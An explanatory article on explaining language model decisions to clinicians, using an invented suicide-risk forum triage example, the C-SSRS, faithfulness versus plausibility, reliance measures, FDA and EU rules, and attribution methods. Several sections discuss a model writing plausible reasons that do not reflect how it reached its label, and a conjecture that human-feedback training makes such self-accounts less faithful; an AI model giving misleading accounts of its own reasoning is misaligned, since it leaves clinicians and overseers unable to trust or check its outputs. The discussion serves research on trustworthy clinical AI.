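# Explaining language model decisions to clinicians in clinical concepts

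## What it means to explain a model's decision to a clinician

Explaining a language model's decision to a clinician means giving reasons for the model's output in terms clinicians use, such as symptoms, findings, items on a rating scale, or criteria in a guideline. These are clinical concepts, units of clinical reasoning with agreed meanings. This work belongs to explainable AI, the field that tries to make the outputs of machine-learning models understandable to people. Much of that field developed to meet the needs of the engineers who build and repair models. Clinicians have different needs because they must decide what to do for a particular patient and are accountable for that decision, whether or not the model was right.

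### One post, three explanations

In an invented example, a mental health charity runs an online forum, and a language model sorts new posts so that a clinician sees the most worrying ones first. One post, on a board headed "Crisis", reads: "Most nights I wish I could go to sleep and not wake up. I have thought about killing myself. I haven't thought about how, and I couldn't do it to my sister." The model labels the post "ideation", meaning thoughts of suicide. The clinician on duty can contact the writer tonight, leave the post for the morning team, or overrule the label.

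One way to explain the label is to shade each word of the post by how much it contributed to the label. Here "killing myself" and "not wake up" are dark and "sister" is pale. The score that sets each shade is called a feature attribution. It is often calculated with Shapley values, which divide the credit for an output among its inputs.

Another explanation uses the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale (C-SSRS), a set of questions clinicians use to grade suicidal thoughts and behaviour. The current screening form, Columbia University's *Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale* (2026), has six questions. Question 1 is about wishing to be dead or to fall asleep for good, and question 2 is "Have you actually had any thoughts of killing yourself?" If the person answers yes to question 2, the interviewer asks about method, intention and plan (questions 3 to 5) and then asks question 6, which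 covers anything the person has ever done or prepared to do to end their life. If the person answers no, the interviewer skips to question 6.

Roy, Zi and colleagues (2023), in *Process Knowledge-infused Learning for Clinician-friendly Explanations*, turned the scale into a rule for labelling posts. Item 1 alone gives "indication", items 1 and 2 give "ideation", items 1 to 5 give "behavior", and all six give "attempt". Under that rule, the explanation of the forum post is that its first sentence satisfies item 1, its second satisfies item 2, nothing satisfies items 3 to 5, and nothing addresses item 6. The clinician can check this, for example by comparing the second sentence with the rater's notes in the Research Foundation for Mental Hygiene's *C SSRS Clinical Practice Screener since last visit 2017 with triage colors* (2017), which define item 2 as general thoughts of ending one's life,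 without method, intent or plan. She also learns that she still needs to ask the writer about past attempts.

The rule of Roy and colleagues differs slightly from the scale, though, so an explanation can use clinical terms throughout and still depart from clinical procedure. On the screening form, a person who has no current suicidal thoughts but took an overdose last month skips from question 2 to question 6 and answers yes. The rule cannot give this person the label "attempt", because that label requires all six items.

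The last explanation is a paragraph that the model itself writes, and it reads like a colleague's note. According to the paragraph, the author expresses both a wish to be dead and active but non-specific suicidal thoughts, with no method or plan, and concern for a sister may be protective.

Highlighting has drawn the most criticism of the three from researchers who work on clinical explanation. Roy and colleagues found the highlighted words for one language model meaningful, but could not tell how they mapped to the concepts in a depression guideline, so a person would have to do that mapping by hand. They conclude that such methods help computer scientists debug models but are of limited use to a clinician making a decision. This judgement comes from people proposing an alternative, but they also report that their own method reached 70% agreement with users, compared with 47% for other explanation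 methods.

### What the model computes, and who wants to know

A language model splits the post into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Many layers of arithmetic then mix those numbers together, so that the numbers for "myself" come to depend on "killing" and on everything else before it. What comes out at the end is a probability for every token that might follow. Gaur and Sheth (2023), in *Building Trustworthy NeuroSymbolic AI Systems*, describe these models accordingly, as probabilistic models that estimate the likelihood of word sequences. The probability of a whole sequence is a product of such steps:

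P(w1, w2, …, wn) = P(w1) × P(w2 | w1) × … × P(wn | w1, …, wn−1)

The charity's software gives the model the post and an instruction to choose among four labels, then takes the label to which the model assigns the highest probability. This procedure does not require a number that represents "item 2 of the C-SSRS", though training may have produced something like it inside the network. When asked for reasons, the model also generates them by predicting probable words, so they are not guaranteed to describe how it chose the label.

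Imrie, Davis and van der Schaar, in *Multiple stakeholders drive diverse interpretability requirements for machine learning in healthcare*, call a model interpretable if a person can understand the cause of its predictions, and they observe that writing out a neural network's computation does not make it interpretable. What counts as understanding the cause depends on who is asking, and they list typical questions for each group. A developer wants to know whether the features the model uses make sense. In the forum case, that would include checking whether the heading "Crisis" pushes posts towards "ideation", a shortcut that would fail on any board with another name. A clinician asks which earlier patients this one resembles, whether the model has learned known medical concepts, and how changing some characteristic would affect the prediction. A patient may most want to know what he can change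 to alter the prediction. A regulator also wants to know what happens when a feature changes, but to compare the answer with current medical understanding.

An auditor investigating a failure needs a different record. *Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation* (2026), a paper on software that combines language models with formal rules, lists three things the auditor needs to know: why the system took a step at that point, what evidence it used, and whether it met the formal constraints. The paper finds no single explanation technique that covers all three.

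Imrie and colleagues also put "what features does the model use?" on the clinician's list. This is compatible with the complaint about highlighted words, because the kind of feature depends on the data. Clinicians already reason with every feature in a model that predicts risk from age, blood pressure and creatinine, but the features of a text model are fragments of words. Imrie and colleagues make the same point about images, where a single pixel carries little meaning of its own.

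Job titles are a rough guide to what people know and what they need from an explanation. Suresh, Gomez and colleagues argue in *Beyond Expertise and Roles* for describing the two separately. For example, while helping to validate the charity's model, a psychiatrist has a clinician's knowledge but needs answers to the questions a developer would ask.

Researchers seldom ask the intended readers to evaluate explanations. *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care* (Ebraheem, Toghranegar and colleagues, 2026) reviews 30 studies that explained deep-learning models of patients' voices and speech. None reported a formal evaluation of the explanations by clinicians, speech-language pathologists or regulators, and about half had only technical authors. The review covers audio rather than written text.

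### User-level explainability

Sheth, Gaur and colleagues (2021), in Amit Sheth's group at the University of South Carolina, criticized "system oriented explanations" in *Knowledge-intensive Language Understanding for Explainable AI*. These explanations trace an output to low-level features or to activity inside the network. The researchers argued that domain experts think in concepts and guidelines, and that an analysis of individual words is of little or no use to them when they evaluate a model. The phrase "user-level explainability" comes from the subtitle of *Process Knowledge-Infused AI*, in which Sheth, Gaur and colleagues (2022) ask for "explanations constructed using concepts that humans can understand and are familiar with". The forum clinician would therefore need an explanation that refers to the scale items rather than the shaded words.

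The 2022 article ties this to process knowledge, which it defines as an ordered set of information that maps to evidence-based guidelines or to the categories experts use. It contrasts process knowledge with a knowledge graph, a network of concepts joined by relations, such as insomnia linked to depression as a symptom. A knowledge graph has structure and can supply context, but it has no order, so it cannot determine which question follows another. The C-SSRS can, because the answer to question 2 determines where the interviewer goes next. The article's examples vary in how ordered they are, though. It likens the C-SSRS to a flow chart but describes the GAD-7, a seven-item anxiety questionnaire, as having a flattened structure. A flat questionnaire mainly contributes a fixed list of things to check.

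Their illustration of user-level explainability uses a catalogue of medical concepts, SNOMED CT (Systematized Nomenclature of Medicine Clinical Terms), rather than an ordered process. The catalogue gives each concept a code and links it to related concepts. A deep-learning model first picks out the important phrases in a post, and a program looks them up in SNOMED CT. From each match, the program follows the links to build a tree of related concepts, stopping when it reaches one that closely resembles an end point of the catalogue or the entry just above it. The clinician then sees coded medical terms next to the shaded words. In the forum case, "thought about killing myself" might lead to an entry for suicidal thoughts.

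This puts the explanation in clinical vocabulary, but the language model did not use SNOMED CT to produce the label. The program made the translation afterwards, so the result is a post-hoc explanation, meaning one computed after the prediction for a model not built to give one. If the shading misrepresents what drove the label, the coded terms repeat the error. Gaur and Sheth acknowledge that post-hoc explanations may be coincidental and may not reflect the model's actual decision-making. They favour building clinical knowledge into the model, so that it bases its decisions on concepts that are "comprehensible and actionable" for clinicians. Roy and colleagues attempt this with process knowledge-infused learning.

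For Gaur and Sheth, user-level explainability implies that people can rely on a system enough to oversee it and check its outputs less. Familiar vocabulary alone cannot justify that reliance, because a clinician who means to check less also needs to know that the explanation is true of the model.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two properties of explanations that earlier work had often conflated: plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects how the model reached its output.

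Suppose an engineer at the charity edits the forum post to test the model. She deletes the second sentence, about killing oneself, and the label stays at "ideation". She restores the sentence and changes the board's heading from "Crisis" to "Sleep", and the label drops to "no concern". On this post, the label depended on the heading rather than the deleted sentence. The model's written explanation, which distinguishes a death wish from active suicidal thoughts, is therefore plausible but unfaithful. A heat map with nearly all its colour on the word "Crisis" would be faithful, but the clinician would probably mistake it for a software error.

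The list of scale items is correct about the writer, since items 1 and 2 are present in the post, but it is unfaithful to the model if a second program matched the items after the model had chosen its label. For this post that hardly matters, because the clinician can read three sentences, see that the items are there, and pick up the telephone. It does matter for the next post, which may contain the same sentences under the heading "Sleep" and never reach her, and it matters when the source is four hundred pages of hospital notes that she has no time to read. An unfaithful explanation can point her to evidence about the patient, but it gives her no reason to expect the model to be right next time.

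Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind. In their example, a judge sees a prediction of reoffending and assumes that the reasons given with it are the ones the model used. They also maintain that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by reading it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. A psychiatrist panel's rating of a written explanation as excellent therefore measures its plausibility rather than its faithfulness.

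Better performance by users does not prove that an explanation is faithful, as Jacovi and Goldberg show with an imaginary system. It highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users learn to distrust the model's output when punctuation is highlighted, and their decisions improve, even though none of the highlights accurately describes what the model did. A good result in a clinical trial of an explanation therefore cannot replace a test of its faithfulness, or the reverse.

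Written reasons are especially prone to this problem. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) conjectures that training a model on human feedback, which teaches it to produce answers people prefer, may make its accounts of its own reasoning less faithful. By contrast, *Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation* treats a trace of formal rules as faithful by construction. For the C-SSRS rule, that claim covers the step from "items 1 and 2 satisfied" to "ideation", but not how a neural network concluded that the second sentence satisfies item 2. Jacovi and Goldberg would not accept that a model is interpretable by design until someone had tested the claim.

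They also expect that no explanation will be perfectly faithful, because every explanation simplifies, and they propose asking how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input. This is still difficult to measure. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers can only use indirect tests, which rest on different assumptions, and the results can vary between tasks and models.

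### Trust, reliance and appropriate reliance

*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes trust from reliance. Trust is an attitude, the belief that an adviser will help one reach one's goals when the outcome is uncertain and one stands to lose. Reliance is the behaviour of following the advice. The forum clinician may distrust the software and still contact the writer because a needless call does little harm, or she may trust it in general and overrule it tonight. Questionnaires about trust therefore cannot replace a record of decisions. People who agree with an AI's conclusion may also examine its reasoning less, according to evidence cited in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026).

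More reliance is an improvement only when the advice is good. The usual goal is appropriate reliance, which means following correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls accepting incorrect advice over-reliance and rejecting correct advice under-reliance. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) noted that usage of "appropriate reliance" varies. Schemmer and colleagues use a stricter definition, which requires the person with advice to outperform both the person alone and the AI alone.

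Their lasting contribution is a way to measure the behaviour. Each participant answers alone, sees the advice, and answers again. Cases in which the first answer already matched the advice drop out, because nobody can tell from them whom the person relied on. Two fractions describe the rest:

RAIR (relative AI reliance) = cases where the person switched to the AI's right answer ÷ all cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right

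RSR (relative self-reliance) = cases where the person kept the right answer ÷ all cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong

Both measures run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Schemmer and colleagues tested them on 200 people recruited online, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Half the participants saw only the AI's verdict, and half also saw the influential words highlighted. Highlighting raised RAIR from 29.6% to 38.9%, a difference at the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.05). RSR fell slightly, from 71.9% to 69.5%, which could easily be chance. Final accuracy was 53.9% without highlights and 56.3% with them, also not a significant difference. The researchers chose the reviews so that half of the AI's advice was wrong, which helps measure RSR, but a hospital would not buy a system that was wrong so often.

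When the model is more accurate than the clinicians, average accuracy can hide a drop in RSR. Suppose clinicians judge whether each of 100 forum posts shows suicidal ideation. At first they are right on 70 posts and the model is right on 80. Both are right on 60 and both are wrong on 10, so they disagree on the other 30. Assume that clinicians never change an answer the model agrees with. The invented figures below compare showing clinicians the label alone with showing them the label plus a persuasive paragraph of reasons.

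| | Label alone | Label with written reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician first wrong, model right (20 posts): switches | 8 | 16 |
| RAIR | 8/20 = 40% | 16/20 = 80% |
| Clinician first right, model wrong (10 posts): keeps answer | 9 | 4 |
| RSR | 9/10 = 90% | 4/10 = 40% |
| Right at the end, including the 60 posts both had right | 77 | 80 |

With the paragraph, clinicians judge three more posts correctly overall, but they also abandon six correct judgements instead of one. Reporting only accuracy would make the paragraph look like a success. Accuracy rises because there are twice as many posts on which the model can correct the clinician as posts on which it can mislead her, and this ratio grows as the model improves. Accuracy also doesn't distinguish between types of error. If the six abandoned judgements were all "yes, ideation", six people at risk would go without a call. Chanda, Wies and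 colleagues (2026) applied both fractions to physicians and give the same warning about averages in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*.

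## Arguments and legal rules on what clinicians need from an explanation

A persuasive explanation can lead clinicians to abandon correct judgements, which is one reason to question whether they need explanations at all. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 papers that argue for or against requiring explainability in clinical AI, and found no consensus and no movement towards one over the six years in which the papers appeared. The dispute is mostly about "black boxes", models whose reasons neither the clinician nor the patient can understand.

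### Why clinicians might need explanations

Clinicians are responsible for their decisions, including those they make with software. Suppose the charity's model labels a post "no concern", the clinician leaves it for the morning, and the person who wrote it dies overnight. She must then defend her decision without knowing why the model chose that label. Several papers in the review argue that it is unfair to hold her responsible without giving her the means to judge the label. They also raise the concern that when an unexplained label contradicts her own reading of the post, she cannot weigh one against the other and may follow the software simply because that is easier to defend.

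Clinicians also have to justify decisions to patients. A patient who hears why he needs a treatment can object, supply a missing fact or refuse it. Some of the papers conclude that informed consent requires the clinician to explain the algorithm to the patient.

Explanations might also expose errors. McCoy and colleagues, quoted by Blackman and Veerapen, describe a model in which asthma lowered the predicted risk of severe pneumonia. Patients with asthma had done well because hospitals treated them aggressively in intensive care. A clinician can spot the danger if an explanation lists asthma as lowering risk, but not from a low risk score alone.

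The philosopher Alex John London replies that the model correctly estimated the risk of death under standard care from its data, and that with fuller treatment records it would have learned that asthma is dangerous without intensive care. Even if he is right, someone still had to see what the model had learned in order to notice that the hospital needed a different estimate. The example doesn't show that this person must be the clinician at the bedside, since a developer could find the problem before release.

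### Why validated accuracy might be enough

London argues that medicine already relies on treatments that work for unknown reasons, and that careful testing is often a better guide than theory. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing more tissue would prevent recurrence, until trials showed otherwise. McCoy and colleagues cite paracetamol, metformin and many antidepressants, whose mechanisms are partly or entirely unclear. They see no reason to require more than a trial for a model if a trial is enough for a drug.

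Blackman and Veerapen largely agree and add their own comparisons. Doctors diagnose idiopathic illness, which has no known cause, and reach some diagnoses only by excluding the alternatives. About half of the recommendations in clinical guidelines rest on expert opinion alone, yet clinicians weigh them sensibly.

The comparison with drugs has two weaknesses. One is that a model's accuracy is less likely than a drug's effect to hold in a new setting. A model for detecting diabetic eye disease outperformed ophthalmologists during development, but it could not grade many images from a hospital in Thailand because the lighting there was poor. Blackman and Veerapen answer that a clinician can compare her patient with the people in the training data, and that this requires developers to be open about how they built the model, not to explain each output. This works for age or ethnicity, which a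 developer can list, but it would not reveal that the charity's model depends on the heading "Crisis", because nobody would have known to list that.

The comparison is also weak because a doctor who prescribes lithium knows why she chose it for this patient, even if she doesn't know how it works. A critic quoted in the review notes that she could decide against it if the patient differed too much from those in the trials. With a black box, she doesn't know the reasons for the choice. A better comparison is a colleague with an excellent record who recommends lithium but refuses to say why.

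Opponents of requiring explanations have stronger arguments about consent and liability. Consent has traditionally required clinicians to describe a treatment's risks and benefits, not how it works. In liability cases, courts ask whether the clinician acted reasonably, and one reviewed paper predicts that expert witnesses will examine a model's training and validation records rather than its explanations.

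Blackman and Veerapen also object that many arguments for explainability confuse using a black box with obeying one. They accept that fairness and European fundamental rights count against black boxes that decide alone, but not against a clinician treating the output as one opinion among several. For treatment recommendations, they argue that a clinician who has other information can reason without the explanation, and one who has none cannot assess it. This leaves out a common situation, in which the information exists but the clinician has no time to find it. An explanation that directs her to the relevant line in four hundred pages of notes lets her check a recommendation she could otherwise only accept or ignore.

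### Two objections to post-hoc explanation

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, accept the aims of explainability but doubt that current post-hoc methods achieve them for individual patients. One of their examples is a heat map over a chest X-ray that a model has labelled as pneumonia. The bright area may contain an opacity in the lung, the edge of the heart and some texture left by the scanner. The map shows where the model was sensitive, but not which of these features affected the result or whether the model used them sensibly. The clinician has to guess, and usually assumes that the model relied on the feature she would have relied on. The researchers therefore advise against requiring clinical models to be explainable. They recommend thorough validation, including at hospitals that did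 not supply the training data, and would keep explanations for developers and auditors who study a model's behaviour across many cases.

One reply is that every useful explanation simplifies. Blackman and Veerapen quote a defender of explainability who compares its methods with the ideal gas law, which is literally false of real gases but still explains how they behave. The comparison is limited because physicists know the conditions under which the gas law fails, while a heat map comes with no description of when it fails.

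Ghassemi and colleagues are right that a heat map cannot show whether a single decision is correct, but validation cannot show this either. If validation finds that the charity's model labels 95% of posts correctly, the clinician still does not know whether tonight's post is among the other 5%. A claim she can check against the post itself might help, such as a claim that its second sentence satisfies item 2.

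Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, goes further in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019). She argues that a post-hoc explanation cannot be completely faithful, because one that reproduced everything the model computed would make the original model unnecessary. If one explanation in ten is wrong and users cannot tell which, they have reason to distrust them all. Rudin therefore recommends models that are interpretable from the start, such as short lists of if-then rules or scoring systems, wherever they perform equally well. In her main example, a few rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted re-arrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary risk score used in American courts.

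Blackman and Veerapen object with an argument from optimization. Let A be the set of all algorithms that can do a task and E the explainable ones among them. Then

best performance in E ≤ best performance in A

because everything in E is also in A. They infer that a demand for explainability carries a "non-negative performance cost". The inequality is correct, but zero is a non-negative number, and Rudin's claim is precisely that the cost is often about zero. Nor does the inequality describe what developers achieve in practice. With limited data they rarely find the best member of A, and a constraint drawn from medical knowledge can help them find a good one. It also ranks algorithms working alone, while patients depend on the joint performance of algorithm and clinician.

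Rudin's proposal is harder to apply to language models. Her evidence is strongest for tables of meaningful variables, such as age and number of offences. With a forum post, a person or a model must first read the text to extract such variables. Even with an interpretable rule for the C-SSRS items, a developer will probably need a neural network to do that reading.

### Which premises are empirical

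Much of this dispute depends on facts that researchers can measure. Both sides make assumptions about whether explanations help clinicians reject wrong outputs. Blackman and Veerapen cite evidence that clinicians struggle to tell accurate predictions from inaccurate ones, and other researchers have used deliberately biased models to test directly whether explanations help. Researchers can also measure how much accuracy a team gives up for interpretability and how much a model loses at a new hospital, but the answers will differ between tasks and sites.

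Another assumption is that people who can see inside a model can correct it. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested this on language models that had missed urgent cases in written patient vignettes. The most successful intervention left about three-quarters of the missed cases uncorrected.

No experiment can settle whether a patient is owed reasons that would not change their treatment, or how a clinician and a manufacturer should share the blame for an error, but evidence can rule out some answers. For example, if explanations do not help clinicians find errors, a hospital could not use the fact that it supplied them to justify placing more of the blame on the clinician.

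### What a usable explanation would have to contain

The arguments on both sides suggest six requirements. The table applies each to the forum post and gives the failure it should prevent.

| Requirement | What the forum clinician would get | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar concepts | Items of the C-SSRS instead of shaded words | She has to translate the explanation herself and gets it wrong |
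| Link to patient evidence | The sentence that satisfies each item | The model reports a symptom that the patient never mentioned |
| Decision rule | "Items 1 and 2 present, so 'ideation'" | The findings are correct but the label does not follow from them |
| Faithfulness | A tested account of what moved the label, including the board's heading | Good reasons conceal a shortcut that will fail on another post |
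| Uncertainty and missing data | "The post does not mention past attempts" | She takes missing information for a negative answer |
| A way to check or correct it in the time available | A link to each sentence, and a button that removes an item and recalculates the label | She accepts the explanation because checking it would take too long |

The objections show why an explanation needs more than familiar concepts. It should make a specific claim about the patient rather than just highlight a region, as in the X-ray example, and Rudin argues that it should be faithful to the model. The decision rule also matters because a bad rule can turn correct findings into a wrong decision. For example, the rule used by Roy and colleagues misses some recent attempts.

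Some of the requirements conflict. No item of the C-SSRS corresponds to a board's heading, so a faithful explanation of the edited post would have to use non-clinical terms to report that a non-clinical feature drove the label. An explanation limited to clinical concepts has to omit or disguise this. More complete explanations also take longer to read, and a clinician with forty posts to review before midnight will not read a page of caveats for each one.

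The six requirements come from arguments, which cannot show that an explanation meeting all of them improves care. Other evidence on what clinicians need comes from their own statements of what they want and from controlled experiments.

### The US rule: an independently reviewable basis

American law does not require clinical software to explain itself. It offers an incentive instead. Since the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some decision support software has fallen outside the legal definition of a medical device, and so outside the device rules of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The statute, which the US government publishes as govinfo's *Title 21—Food and Drugs § 360j*, sets four conditions:

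1. The software does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory diagnostic devices, or patterns or signals from systems that acquire them, such as an electrocardiograph.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
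4. It enables the professional to "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that the developer does not intend her to rely primarily on them.

Software that fails any of these conditions can still be sold, but FDA may regulate it as a device, which can include review before sale. In effect, the statute accommodates both sides of the academic dispute, because a developer can either let clinicians review the basis for the software's recommendations or answer to FDA for its safety and effectiveness.

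FDA set out its reading of the conditions on 29 January 2026 in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document that binds neither the agency nor the public. To meet the fourth condition, FDA recommends that developers

- state the intended use, users and patients;
- identify the input information, why it matters and how good it must be;
- describe in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm, including the data and the results of clinical studies;
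- show the professional relevant facts about the patient, along with anything missing, corrupted or unexpected in the input.

The FDA adds that professionals benefit from seeing how the software applied its logic to the patient, for example by matching the patient's data to the criteria in a guideline. It also warns developers against overloading the reader and recommends putting the information most relevant to the decision first.

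Two worked examples in the guidance show how much detail FDA expects. One program ranks authorized treatments for depression by searching a database of clinical studies. It identifies its users and inputs and allows enough time for review, but it does not provide the full study reports or identify the studies that best match the patient. FDA therefore treats it as a device. FDA also treats a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram as a device, partly because the clinician cannot learn which key variables influenced the recommendation.

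Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions can be disqualified however well it explains its recommendations, because FDA does not accept that a professional can independently review their basis. One reason FDA gives is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions. Its 2022 guidance had placed the limit on time-sensitive decisions under the third condition. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's analysis, points out that FDA moved the limit without defining which decisions are time-critical.

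The charity's model would probably not qualify for the exemption. FDA treats software as a device if it raises an alarm about a life-threatening condition, such as stroke or sepsis, and a label that prompts a call the same night looks similar. A single label such as "ideation" may also be too specific an output for the third condition. However, FDA does not intend to enforce its requirements where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise qualifies. The exemption would not apply if volunteers rather than health professionals read the labels.

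The word "basis" in the fourth condition can mean the evidence that supports a recommendation or the process that produced it, and only the second meaning requires a faithful explanation. The two are the same in a program that applies a published guideline step by step, but they can differ in a language model, as when the scale items are present in the post but the heading determined the label. FDA's references to applied logic and influential variables suggest that it wants a true account of the process. Yet it recommends no test of whether the stated variables influenced the output, and it mentions usability testing only as something developers may need in some cases. A language model might therefore give the clinician accurate quotations and a relevant guideline to review while revealing little about what determined its answer.

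The FDA has not yet settled how to regulate such models. In August 2026 it published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that asks for views on how to assess and monitor them but changes no policy. The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. MedTech Dive, a trade publication, reported after the paper appeared that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way.

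### The European rules: transparency, oversight and a right to explanation

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, sets requirements for high-risk AI systems. These include AI in medical devices that need an outside body's assessment under EU law, a group that covers most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. Annex III of the Act also lists high-risk uses, including the triage of patients in emergency health care.

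Article 13 requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers, such as hospitals, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover accuracy, known risks and, "where applicable", the system's capacity to provide information relevant to explaining its output. A provider must therefore describe this capacity if its system has it, but the article does not clearly require every system to have it.

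Article 14 requires the provider to enable the people who oversee the system to understand its capacities and limitations, watch for malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or reverse it. This comes closer than the US condition to requiring a means of correction. The word "correctly" also implies that a misleading explanation would defeat the purpose, though the Act sets no test of faithfulness. Basu and colleagues argue that rules of this kind assume that people who can interpret a system can also correct its errors, and their own results cast doubt on that assumption.

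Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions made using a high-risk system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, who must also believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The right covers only the uses listed in Annex III, so a system that is high-risk solely because it is a medical device falls outside it. Where the right applies, a hospital must explain its own decision and the part the system played, which it could often do without knowing which features influenced the model's output.

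Under the Act as passed in 2024, the duties on Annex III uses were to apply from 2 August 2026 and those on medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest, so later amendments may have changed the original dates. In December 2025 it also proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act under which Articles 13 and 14 would no longer apply to them directly.

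The General Data Protection Regulation, an older law, comes nearest to requiring faithful explanations. It entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. Lawyers long disagreed over whether this created a right to explanation, partly because the clearest wording is in a recital, which is not binding. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a case about credit scoring, that a person can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. The court added that a complex formula would not be enough, but that telling the person how far different data would have changed the result might be. The engineer at the charity made a similar comparison when she altered the heading and watched the label change. But the ruling concerns automated decisions, so it may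 not apply when a clinician reads the post and makes up her own mind.

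## What word-level attribution can and cannot tell a clinician

The charity's engineer measured one word's influence by hand when she changed the board's heading from "Crisis" to "Sleep" and watched the label drop. Word-level attribution automates this kind of experiment. A program scores each word by deleting or altering words in the text, or by reading numbers from inside the model. Four common methods are LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and attention displays. These methods, and many of their best-known tests, are older than today's large language models.

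### How a word gets its score

LIME stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to imitate any classifier in the neighbourhood of a single text, using a formula simple enough to read. For the forum post, it works like this:

1. Make a large number of copies of the post, perhaps 5,000, and delete random words from each.
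2. Run the model on every copy and record the output.
3. Give each copy a weight that shrinks as the copy becomes less like the original.
4. Choose a small number of words and fit a linear formula that predicts the output from which of them are present, with the heavier copies counting for more.

The scores are the coefficients of the formula. Because the copies are random, a second run can give different scores, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns against overlooking the uncertainty in LIME's explanations.

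Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which calculates Shapley values. These come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. The score of word i is

φᵢ = Σ over all S ⊆ F∖{i} of [ |S|! × (|F| − |S| − 1)! ÷ |F|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

F is the set of all the words, S is any subset that leaves out word i, |S| is the number of words in S, and v(S) is the model's output when it is given only the words in S. The last bracket is the change in output when word i is added to S. The fraction before it is the share of all orderings in which exactly the words in S come before i. The score is therefore the average change in output from adding word i, over every order in which the words could be added.

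Take the text "not suicidal". Suppose a model gives a risk score of 0.10 with neither word, 0.80 with "suicidal" alone, 0.10 with "not" alone and 0.15 with both. Two words can arrive in two orders, so each change has a weight of one half:

"suicidal": ½ × (0.80 − 0.10) + ½ × (0.15 − 0.10) = +0.375

"not": ½ × (0.10 − 0.10) + ½ × (0.15 − 0.80) = −0.325

The two scores add up to +0.05, the rise from 0.10 with no words to 0.15 with both. Lundberg and Lee showed that only Shapley values guarantee this sum while also giving absent words a score of zero and never lowering a word's score when its contribution grows.

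Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced integrated gradients, which don't require deleting any words. A gradient is the rate at which the output responds to a tiny change in one of the numbers that represent a word. The gradient at the finished text can mislead, because a model that is already certain hardly responds to small changes, even in the decisive word. The method therefore starts from a baseline input x′, usually all zeros for text, moves in a straight line to the real input x, and accumulates the gradient on the way:

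score of input number i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

F is the model's output, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real text. A word's score is the sum of the results for all the numbers that represent the word. In theory, the scores add up to the difference in output between the real text and the baseline, but in practice a computer approximates the integral with 20 to 300 steps.

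Attention displays need the least computation because they only shade words by weights the model has already calculated. Each layer calculates these attention weights, which set how much each position in the text draws on every other position. Roy and colleagues used such a tool to produce the depression highlights that they could not map to a guideline. Sundararajan and colleagues had already cautioned that attention is only one of several ways a word can affect the output, at least in the recurrent networks of the time.

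### Words are not findings, and scores are not rules

A clinician who reads "not suicidal" in a note understands that the patient denies suicidal thoughts. The Shapley values treat the two words separately, showing that "suicidal" raised the risk score and "not" lowered it, with "suicidal" shaded darker. They don't show that "not" applies to "suicidal". A model that ignored word order, and had only learned that "not" is more common in low-risk posts, could produce the same two values, even for a patient who wrote "suicidal and not sleeping".

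Ribeiro and colleagues illustrated LIME with a medical case that avoids this problem. Their imaginary model predicts flu, and the explanation lists "sneeze" and "headache" in favour and "no fatigue" against. A doctor can use that list only because someone had already turned the patient's history into findings, with "no fatigue" as a single item. LIME would score "no" and "fatigue" separately if it were applied to the words of a raw note.

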